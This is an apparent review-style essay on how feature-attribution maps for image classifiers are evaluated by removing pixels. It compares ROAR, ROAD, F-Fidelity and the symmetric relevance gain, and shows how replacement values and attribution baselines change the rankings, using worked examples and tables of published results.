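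This matters more because explanation methods differ in how strange they make the images. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, found that removing pixels from ImageNet pictures in a random order lowered VGG-16's accuracy faster than removing them in Grad-CAM's order, most relevant first. Random removal scatters holes over the whole picture, while Grad-CAM's coarse map removes one region at a time and leaves the rest intact. That difference is a likelier reason for the faster drop than random numbers explaining VGG-16 better than Grad-CAM does.

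### ROAR: training again on the altered images

ROAR stands for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-rated 10% of pixels with the mean colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network from random weights on each altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the matching test set. A steep fall counts in the explanation method's favour.

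Hooker and colleagues scored 18 versions of explanation methods and controls on ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (birds). They trained five networks on each altered dataset, for a total of 450 networks per original dataset. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Only two of its variants clearly beat the random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

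Retraining changes the question, because the new network is not the one that the maps explain. The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR illustrates the difference. Each example has 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a} z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

Only four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features carry the signal $z$ that determines the label. Hooker et al. fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they regarded as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with the retraining that ROAR uses, it held steady until all 12 were gone. They concluded that ROAR had correctly exposed the bad ranking.

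But the original model does use the 12 uninformative features. The noise $\eta$ enters all 16 features, and a least-squares fit gives weight to the uninformative ones to subtract it. Removing them makes this model's predictions worse, while a new model can learn to cancel the noise using the remaining four. ROAR therefore measures which features contain information about the label that a new network can't recover from the others, not which features the existing network relies on.

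Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with redundant features. If two features carry the same information, the retrained network's accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original network used only one. They measure accuracy at several levels of removal so that they can detect a sudden drop at the higher levels.

### How the removed region can reveal the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identified a more serious fault. Suppose a network must classify whether an object is in the left or right half of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so MoRF overwrites it with the mean colour. This leaves a flat patch where the object was, which a retrained network can use to classify the picture correctly. Accuracy then stays at 100%, and the good map gets the worst possible score.

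The general argument uses mutual information. $I(A; B)$ is the number of bits that knowing $A$ tells us about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the record of which pixels were removed) and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. For example, with two equally common classes and half a bit of information, the best possible classifier is between 75% and 89% accurate. On the right, the first term is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second term is the class information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that the altered image alone does not reveal.

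In the left-or-right task, the remaining background contains no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask reveals the class completely, so the second term is 1 bit. If the filling colour appears nowhere else, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the altered image, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. If the filling were so good that the altered image contained no information about the mask, the third term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0, the correct value.

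LeRF has the same weakness in the opposite direction, because high accuracy gives a good score. A useless map that removes pixels from the top for one class and from the bottom for the other would get a perfect score.

To measure the leak on real images, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. A small network could also identify almost perfectly which pixels the mean colour had replaced.

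The leak is less surprising because, in ROAR as described in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023), each map explains the class that the trained network predicted, so the mask can reveal that prediction. In the experiments by Rong and colleagues, the retrained accuracy for the same SmoothGrad version was 74.9% with the top 10% of pixels removed and 73.7% with 70% removed. A curve that flat gives little information about the importance of the pixels.

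### Noisy linear imputation

Rong and colleagues wanted to fill in removed pixels in a way that hides the mask, without the computation a generative model requires. Their method, noisy linear imputation, relies on the similarity of neighbouring pixels. In CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 for direct neighbours and 0.82 for diagonal ones.

1. For each removed pixel, write an equation that sets it equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights sum to 1.
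2. Insert the known values of the neighbours that survive.
3. Solve all the equations together, since removed pixels may be neighbours of one another.
4. Add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network can't detect the exact averages.

Suppose two adjacent pixels $a$ and $b$ are missing, and their surviving neighbours contribute 0.40 to $a$ and 0.50 to $b$. The equations are $a = 0.40 + b/6$ and $b = 0.50 + a/6$, which give $a \approx 0.50$ and $b \approx 0.58$. A large hole produces thousands of such equations, but each has at most nine unknowns, so a computer solves them quickly.

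### Twelve strategies on two datasets

The full comparison covers twelve strategies: with or without retraining, MoRF or LeRF, and three fillings. The fillings are the fixed mean colour, noisy linear imputation, and a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to complete pictures. Each strategy ranked the same eight explanation methods, namely integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each alone and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Rong and colleagues ranked the methods at each removal level and computed the Spearman correlation between strategies:

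| Strategies compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10: MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10: with and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10: with and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Food-101: MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
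| Food-101: MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |
| Food-101: with and without retraining, MoRF | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Food-101: with and without retraining, LeRF | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

On CIFAR-10 with retraining, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients ranked last of the four integrated gradients variants under MoRF and first under LeRF when the filling was a fixed colour. With linear filling, it ranked first under both. The masks were the same in both cases, so the filling must have caused the change.

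Linear filling also made the rankings with and without retraining similar on both datasets, and Rong and colleagues concluded that evaluators could skip the retraining. They named the procedure ROAD, for "remove and debias". On the same hardware, evaluating integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD.

That conclusion applies only to rankings. Even with linear filling, the altered images were still unusual inputs for the original network. For the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients under MoRF, accuracy with and without retraining was nearly the same after 10% of the pixels were removed (69.7% and 67.7%), but after 50% were removed, it was 67.5% with retraining and 45.6% without.

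The Food-101 results are less favourable than the paper's main text suggests. Under ROAD, which uses linear filling without retraining, the MoRF and LeRF rankings were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. Filling with a fixed colour gave a higher correlation of 0.32. Rong and colleagues describe the ROAD result as a slight decrease and explain that the curves were often so close that small differences changed the order.

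That explanation is reasonable, but it is also a reason for caution about the CIFAR-10 correlations. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of eight items varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.38. Averaging over removal levels reduces this variation only partly, because a method's rank at one level is closely tied to its rank at the next. Rong and colleagues report errors of at most 0.05, but these come from repeating the runs with the same eight methods. A different set of methods could change the correlations by much more.

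### Why the two orders can disagree without an error

MoRF and LeRF can also give opposite rankings when nothing leaks and the altered inputs cause no trouble. Suppose a network recognises a cat from its ears and whiskers. It outputs 0.6 if at least one ear is visible and adds 0.3 if the whiskers are. Map P ranks the features as left ear, whiskers, right ear. Map Q ranks them as left ear, right ear, whiskers. Removing one feature at a time gives these outputs:

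| Features removed | MoRF, map P | MoRF, map Q | LeRF, map P | LeRF, map Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Q scores better under MoRF because its area is smaller, while P scores better under LeRF because its area is larger. A map does well under MoRF if it lists every feature that could support the prediction, including spares, since the output holds up until the last spare is removed. LeRF favors maps that put a small sufficient set at the top, where a second ear is unnecessary. Q is therefore the better choice for a user who wants to know what it would take to destroy the prediction, and P for one who wants the shortest adequate justification.

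Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. Using agreement as evidence still makes some sense, because if changing the filling makes unrelated rankings similar, the old filling was probably distorting at least one of them.

However, high agreement does not show that either ranking is right. On CIFAR-10, ROAD's LeRF ranking had a correlation of 0.58 with its MoRF ranking, but 0.81 with the MoRF ranking from fixed-colour filling without retraining, the kind of test that ROAR and ROAD were meant to replace. Agreement also does not rule out a bias that affects both orders.

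### A preference for blurred maps

Linear filling does not remove the bias towards smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gave an early sign of this bias. In its ROAR test on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap.

Song and colleagues studied the effect systematically in a paper that they revised for a 2026 workshop. They took finished maps and either blurred them or applied max-pooling, which replaces each value with the largest one nearby. Neither operation uses the network or the image. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, such an operation can't add information about the network to the map. They compared the processed and original maps on three datasets, with nine kinds of map and three removal levels:

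| Score | Max-pooling improved it | Blurring improved it |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 comparisons | 76 of 81 comparisons |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 comparisons | 78 of 81 comparisons |

These counts show the direction of each change but not its size, and the 81 comparisons share datasets and maps. Some of the changes may also occur because blurring can make a noisy map more accurate without adding information, just as averaging several thermometer readings gives a better estimate of the temperature.

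A comparison of two random controls rules out that explanation for at least part of the effect. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each picture, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle, chosen at random without using the network. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels removed and 28% with the rectangle removed. At 90% removal, it was 62% and 5%. A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large hole. Wang and Wang found the reverse without retraining, with scattered removal doing more damage than removing Grad-CAM's regions. Retraining therefore changes the bias of the score from favouring scattered maps to favouring compact ones.

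### F-Fidelity: one fine-tuned network for every method

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, an ICLR 2025 paper, adapt the network to missing pixels without showing it any explanation. The procedure is:

1. Copy the network and fine-tune the copy (train it a little further) on images with random features removed, up to a share $\beta$ of the image.
2. For the map under test, take the $s$ highest-rated features and remove a random share $\alpha$ of them, but never more than $\beta$ of the whole image.
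3. Repeat with other random choices and average the loss of accuracy. This corresponds to MoRF.
4. Do the same with the features outside the top $s$, which corresponds to LeRF.

In an image of 1,000 pixels with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the test removes 50 of the top 100 pixels. It would remove 250 of the top 500, but the limit is 100. The masks used in fine-tuning don't depend on any attribution map, so the network can't learn to predict the class from their shape. One fine-tuned network also works for every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

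The masks used in fine-tuning still don't fully match those used in testing. If the top 100 pixels form a block, removing 50 of them makes a dense hole, which evenly scattered random masks would almost never produce.

To check the score, Zheng and colleagues built sets of maps with a known order of quality by adding increasing amounts of random noise to a map from an established method. Each set had six versions, from intact to pure noise, which a sound evaluation should rank by noise level. The table shows the rank correlation with the known order under MoRF for ResNet classifiers, with signs set so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse. Fidelity is the score without retraining. R-Fidelity, from some of the same researchers, removes random subsets without fine-tuning.

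| Dataset and map | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the maps in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order and scored pure noise above the original map. F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in all four rows. But R-Fidelity was also perfect in three of them, so most of the improvement came from removing random subsets. Fine-tuning clearly helped only in the hardest case.

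Under LeRF, all four scores recovered the known order perfectly in all four cases. Removal order therefore mattered more here than retraining did. This doesn't make LeRF the better order in general, because the test only measures whether a score can detect added noise, which is easier than ranking two different methods that each have their own systematic errors.

Whether Fidelity needs adapting also depends on the data. Plain Fidelity was already close to perfect for LSTM networks (an older kind of language model) that classified film reviews or answered yes-or-no questions. Zheng and colleagues recommend first measuring how much accuracy the network loses when random features are removed, and using plain Fidelity if the loss is small.

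### Signs again: the 2025 objection to ROAR

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) trace ROAR's poor results to negative attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so those with the most negative attributions are removed last. These pixels can still be very informative because they are evidence for another class.

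Removal can even make such a feature more informative. Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 100 pictures each, and stripes appear in 40 pictures of class A, 80 of class B and no others. Stripes count for B and against A, so removing the highest-rated features deletes the stripes from B's pictures but not from A's. The share of striped pictures that belong to A rises from one third to 100%, and the information that stripes give about A rises from 0.04 to 0.15 bits. This resembles the leak that Rong and colleagues described, since the new network learns from what the evaluator chose to remove.

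Cai and colleagues tested two remedies. One ranks features by absolute value. The other reverses the order and keeps the highest-rated features, which is LeRF with retraining. These are the retrained accuracies, in per cent, when only a tenth of the pixels remain:

| Dataset and pixels kept | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, lowest-rated tenth (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
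| MNIST, highest-rated tenth (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, lowest-rated tenth | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, highest-rated tenth | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL10, lowest-rated tenth | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL10, highest-rated tenth | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

(STL10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.)

In the ROAR rows, those for the lowest-rated tenth, every method does worse than random, as in 2018. If the attribution baseline on MNIST is black, integrated gradients gives all background pixels a score of zero, so the lowest-rated tenth consists largely of pixels with negative scores on the digit itself. This would explain the method's result there. The objection also casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in 2018. Both produce only non-negative values, so ROAR removed their features by magnitude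 but removed those of the other methods by signed value.

Signs may not fully explain the results. On CIFAR-10, a network learned as much from the tenth of pixels that SmoothGrad rated lowest as from the tenth it rated highest. This could happen if both ends of the map matter, but also if both masks reveal the class. Keeping the highest-rated pixels instead of removing them does not stop the mask from revealing the class, because filling the other pixels with a fixed value leaves the mask visible.

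Cai and colleagues also reduce the computation that retraining requires. Their fastest version starts from the explained network and retrains only its final layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also keeps the evaluation closer to the network that the maps explain. On ImageNet it gave sensible results for a ResNet-50, but integrated gradients scored no better than random for SwinT, a transformer. They suspect that the cause is the straight path that integrated gradients follows from the baseline. Adding noise along the path restored its performance.

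Proponents of the new versions mainly argue that the rankings match theory, which they say predicts that integrated gradients should beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad the gradient. But a score chosen because it ranks integrated gradients first isn't independent evidence for integrated gradients. The ranking is also less uniform than they claim, since the lead on CIFAR-10 with full retraining (83.9 against 83.5) is smaller than the spread between runs.

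Both recent papers support the 2022 finding that ROAR can misrank methods, and F-Fidelity is designed on the assumption that masks can leak the class. The papers give less support to the claim that a better filling makes retraining unnecessary, because the methods in both still adapt the network to missing pixels. Neither paper's main experiments include ROAD, so they don't show whether fine-tuning is better than linear filling. Cai and colleagues object to ROAD in principle. They argue that a method such as integrated gradients measures importance relative to a baseline, so an evaluation that fills the removed pixels with something else tests a different claim. However, filling with the baseline favours methods that use one.

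## Replacement values and contradictory rankings

The values that replace the removed parts of an image can change which explanation method ranks first, even when the network and the methods stay the same. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ranked the same methods in 40 setups and got 17 different rankings with MoRF and 23 with LeRF. When they subtracted the MoRF area from the LeRF area, they got only seven. The subtraction doesn't remove the advantage a method gets when the replacement value equals its own attribution baseline, or show which replacement makes sense for a particular kind of data.

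### Forty setups

Blücher and colleagues used 100 ImageNet pictures and two ResNet-50 networks with different training procedures. They cut each picture into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 patches, gave each patch the average attribution of its pixels, and removed whole patches. With five replacements, this makes 40 setups:

| Replacement | What fills a removed patch |
|---|---|
| Mean colour | The average colour of the dataset |
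| Histogram colour | One colour drawn from those in the same picture |
| Training image | Pixels from a random training picture |
| Classical inpainting | Values computed from the surrounding pixels |
| Diffusion inpainting | A patch that a generative model paints to fit the rest of the picture |

They ranked six explanation methods and a random control. The methods were LRP, gradient times input, the gradient in absolute values, integrated gradients, and noise-averaged versions of the last two. Three of them are enough to show the disagreement:

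| Replacement and order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training image, MoRF | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |
| Training image, LeRF | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting, MoRF | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting, LeRF | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |

Integrated gradients always ranks first or last of the three, and an evaluator who ran only one of these tests would not know that the others disagree. The count of distinct rankings somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes rankings that differ only in the order of two nearly tied methods at the bottom, but the methods at the top also changed places.

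### A score for the replacement itself

To compare the replacements, Blücher and colleagues remove the patches in random order and compute the area under the resulting curve:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n} \hat{y}_s(\pi)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a random order of the $n$ patches, and $\hat{y}_s(\pi)$ is the probability of the originally predicted class after the first $s$ patches are removed. $R$ is the reference-out-of-model-scope score (R-OMS). Despite the name, a high value is good, because it means the network can still use what remains of the picture, while a low value means the replacement disrupts its prediction.

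Diffusion inpainting consistently had the highest scores. Patches from training images had low scores, even though they come from real photographs, because the network receives contradictory evidence from the patch and the rest of the image.

Patch size also matters. The mean colour, histogram colours and training images scored better with a few large patches, while both kinds of inpainting scored better with many small ones, which are easier to reconstruct. Filling with the mean colour is therefore a different test with 25 patches than with 5,000. The three simple fillings also scored higher when the segments followed the outlines of objects. Blücher and colleagues connect this with the leak through the mask that Rong and colleagues described.

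A high R-OMS doesn't prove that a replacement removes anything, because filling each patch with its own original pixels would get the best score. Light blur comes close to this, and a diffusion model might redraw a bird's missing wing from the rest of the bird.

Blücher and colleagues report some evidence against the second worry. They tested a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some of them out. Leaving patches out can't redraw anything, yet its R-OMS was close to that of diffusion inpainting, and the network's internal activations were similar. This is a good control, but it covers only one network.

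### Which order has room to separate the methods

R-OMS also determines how much a good map can improve on a random one. Under MoRF, a good map makes the output fall faster than random removal does, so its gain is $R - M$, where $M$ is the MoRF area. This gain is at most $R$ because the area can't go below 0. Under LeRF, the gain is $L - R$, where $L$ is the LeRF area, and it is at most $1 - R$.

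With a harsh replacement and an R-OMS of 0.1, a perfect map can gain only 0.1 under MoRF but 0.9 under LeRF. With a gentle replacement and an R-OMS of 0.8, it can gain more under MoRF. The experiments matched this reasoning, as the average distance between the methods' curves correlated with R-OMS at 0.88 under MoRF and −0.92 under LeRF.

For MoRF, the replacements that separate the methods best are therefore also the ones the network handles best, but for LeRF these two aims conflict. In the setups with the lowest R-OMS, the random control beat established methods in both orders, so a wide spread between curves in those setups is poor evidence about the methods.

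Blücher and colleagues also measured how close each setup's ranking came to the most common one, giving more weight to the top places. This closeness correlated with R-OMS at 0.79 under MoRF but only 0.45 under LeRF, where the number of patches alone had a slightly higher correlation (0.53). The LeRF rankings agreed most at medium R-OMS values, and a correlation can understate a relationship that peaks in the middle.

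### The symmetric relevance gain

The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the sum of the two gains:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

The random curve drops out, so the evaluator doesn't need to compute it. A random map scores 0 on average, and the upper limit is 1 for any replacement value.

Invented curves for a single map show what the subtraction can cancel. Suppose that a harsh replacement lowers the output by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 at the three middle steps, regardless of which patches are gone:

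| Share removed | MoRF, gentle | LeRF, gentle | MoRF, harsh | LeRF, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Area | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The harsh replacement makes the map score better under MoRF and worse under LeRF. The SRG is 0.30 with either replacement, because it is the difference between the two areas and the harsh replacement lowers both by the same amount.

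That explains steadier scores but not steadier rankings. If a replacement lowered the curves of all methods equally, the MoRF ranking wouldn't change either. The rankings become steadier because the order with more room produces larger differences, which then dominate the sum. Here are invented areas for two maps, A and B:

| Replacement | MoRF, A | MoRF, B | LeRF, A | LeRF, B | SRG, A | SRG, B |
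|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Harsh | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

A scores better than B under MoRF with the gentle replacement and worse with the harsh one. Under LeRF, the order is reversed. A's two wins are by 0.10 and B's are by only 0.02, so A has the higher SRG with both replacements. The real results follow this pattern. The methods' scores have room to differ under MoRF with diffusion inpainting and under LeRF with training images, and those two tests rank the three methods in the same order.

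The scores for LRP show the same trade-off between the two orders. Across the 40 setups, the variance was 0.0110 for its MoRF gain, 0.0128 for its LeRF gain and 0.0005 for their sum, the SRG. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two gains, so when one fell, the other nearly always rose by a similar amount. Blücher and colleagues describe the SRG as up to ten times more stable, but in their figures its variance is more than twenty times smaller than that of either gain, and its standard deviation about five times smaller. The seven SRG rankings disagreed only on the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

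*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) used the SRG to compare explanations of three ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images, because MoRF and LeRF rank explanations inconsistently when the replacement changes. It used only one replacement, the mean colour of each image, so it relied on the SRG being stable across replacements without testing this.

### What the subtraction leaves in

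In the example with the invented curves, the replacement did the same damage whichever patches were removed, but real damage depends on where those patches are. MoRF and LeRF remove different patches at every step, so one order may leave scattered holes while the other leaves a single large one. The difference in damage then remains in the SRG. Because the order with the larger score differences dominates the SRG, an artefact large enough to determine the ranking under that order can also determine the SRG ranking.

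The damage may be proportional instead of additive. If the harsh replacement halved the gentle outputs at the three middle steps, the SRG would fall from 0.30 to 0.15. If this happened to every map, the ranking would stay the same, but scores from different setups would no longer be comparable.

The network's confidence also limits scores. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, point out that an image with a starting probability of 0.4 has less room to score well than one that starts at 0.9. Confident predictions therefore have more influence on dataset averages. This applies to the SRG too, since neither of its curves normally rises far above its starting point.

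The SRG can also miss real differences between maps. In the earlier cat network example, each map had the same area in both orders, so both get an SRG of 0, the expected score of a random map. Yet one map is better at showing what would destroy the prediction, and the other is better at giving a short justification for it.

To support combining the two orders, Blücher and colleagues cite an earlier result that MoRF and LeRF have the same best map when the model's output is a sum of separate contributions. The cat network's output isn't such a sum, because either ear can stand in for the other. An evaluator who cares about only one of the two questions should report the order that answers it, using a replacement that leaves enough room for scores to differ between maps.

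### When the replacement matches the attribution baseline

Some explanation methods use their own replacement values. For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, integrated gradients with baseline $\bar{x}$ gives pixel $i$ the value $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$. If the evaluator replaces that pixel with the value $r_i$, the output falls by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. When $r_i = \bar{x}_i$, the two expressions are identical, so the map predicts the test result exactly.

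Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1 - 2x_2$ and the pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.1, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

| Baseline of the map, or replacement in the test | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| White | −0.1 | 1.8 |

Each row gives the attributions computed with one baseline value and the falls in output when that value replaces the pixels. An evaluator who replaces pixels with black will prefer the black-baseline map, and one who uses white will prefer the white-baseline map. Neither map is wrong, because each compares the image with a different baseline.

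When the attribution baseline and the replacement value are both black, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero, and removing it doesn't change the output. The attributions also add up to the total fall in output when the whole image is replaced with black. In a deep network, individual attributions don't exactly match the effect of removing each pixel, because that effect depends on the other pixels. If the replacement value is white instead, removing a black pixel can change the output a lot, and the evaluation counts the same map as mistaken.

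In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) tested several baselines on 1,000 images that the classifier Inception V4 had labelled correctly. They replaced the highest-rated pixels with either the mean colour or a blurred version of the image. Baselines of uniform noise or random training images beat most others in both tests. The blurred baseline performed as well as these two only when the replacement was also a blur, as one would expect when the baseline and replacement match.

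This evidence comes from one network and one pairing of a baseline with a matching replacement, and Sturmfels and colleagues call their blur width somewhat arbitrary. They asked whether the noise baseline would also benefit from a noise replacement, but left that test for future work.

Blücher and colleagues measured the advantage more directly. They computed Shapley values four times, each time with a different way of switching features off, and scored every version with all four replacements. The table gives the shortfall in SRG, in thousandths, compared with the version that matches the test:

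| Replacement in the test | Shapley, mean colour | Shapley, training image | Shapley, histogram | Shapley, classical inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 43.5 |
| Training image | 65.2 | 0 | 60.9 | 72.4 |
| Histogram colour | 6.6 | −1.5 | 0 | 35.8 |
| Classical inpainting | 70.1 | 47.6 | 62.1 | 0 |

The matching version came first in three of the four tests and missed first place by 0.0015 in the fourth. The SRG clearly doesn't cancel this effect, since the largest shortfall was 0.072 with the SRG but 0.015 with MoRF alone.

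How much this matters depends on how close the methods are. With classical inpainting as the replacement and 25 patches, the scores were:

| Method | SRG |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, classical inpainting | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| PredDiff, classical inpainting | 0.33 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |

(PredDiff measures the change in output when one patch is removed from the intact image.)

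Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that Shapley values beat every other method even with the replacement that least matched the evaluation's. LRP, which doesn't use a replacement, also beat PredDiff with the matching replacement. The gradient did better than integrated gradients by 0.02, which they call surprising. But matching the replacement improved the score of Shapley values by 0.07, and integrated gradients kept its default zero baseline throughout, so this is weak evidence that the gradient explains the network better.

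Brunke and colleagues found a case in which matching didn't help. RISE, which hides random parts of an image, needs a replacement as well. By default it uses an image that is zero *after* preprocessing. For the ResNet-50 in their experiments, preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the dataset, so this "zero" image is a uniform average colour and not black. (The same ambiguity can make an evaluator match a baseline by accident.)

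One experiment compared RISE and Grad-CAM on a picture of a flamingo by removing one pixel at a time, most relevant first (MoRF). RISE scored better than Grad-CAM when the replacement pixels came from a blurred image, but Grad-CAM scored better when the replacement was the one RISE had used. RISE also scored better with the blur than with its own replacement, but this comparison means less because the two replacements can have different random curves.

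A single image can't show how often this happens, and RISE's results also vary between runs. With standard settings and 32,768 random masks, three runs met Brunke and colleagues' criterion for agreement on only 389 of 1,000 images. They conclude that the available methods of this kind shouldn't be used in practice. Their examples justify distrusting a conclusion drawn from one image, but they don't show that averages over many images are equally unstable.

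A paper that compares attribution methods should at least state each method's baseline alongside the replacement value used in the test. Adding a test with a replacement value that no method uses as its baseline would show whether the ranking depends on a match between the two.

### Healthy tissue as a replacement

Which replacement value is plausible depends on what it means for a feature to be absent. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk from features such as blood sugar. Zero is a common stand-in for a missing value, but a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal. Setting blood sugar to zero would therefore represent a patient in extreme danger rather than one whose level is unknown.

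For a microscope image of a tumour, the natural comparison is the same tissue without the tumour. In *IBO*, Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model only on normal tissue from CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph-node slides, and used it to replace the regions that an attribution map rated highly. A model also trained on tumour tissue might have filled those regions with tumour again.

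The classifier was a ResNet-50 that distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 98.6% accuracy. On 100 tumour images, Afshar and colleagues compared seven methods related to Grad-CAM. They divided each map into five bands by importance, replaced the top four one after another, and ranked the methods by the area under the curve, as in MoRF. They repeated this with five ordinary replacements. The first column of numbers shows how well each map overlapped with the tumour outlines supplied with the slides, and the others give the method's rank:

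| Method | Overlap | Healthy tissue | Blur | Mean colour | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Grad | 0.690 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.648 | 2 | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.647 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.646 | 4 | 2= | 2 | 6 |
| Score-CAM | 0.645 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.644 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.426 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

(Histogram colours and noisy linear imputation gave the same order as blur, with Grad-CAM just ahead of XGrad-CAM.)

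The same methods ranked best and worst under every replacement, but XGrad-CAM fell from second with the mean colour to sixth with black. Afshar and colleagues treat the ranking by overlap as the correct one. Replacement with healthy tissue matched this ranking for five of the seven methods, compared with at most three for any other replacement.

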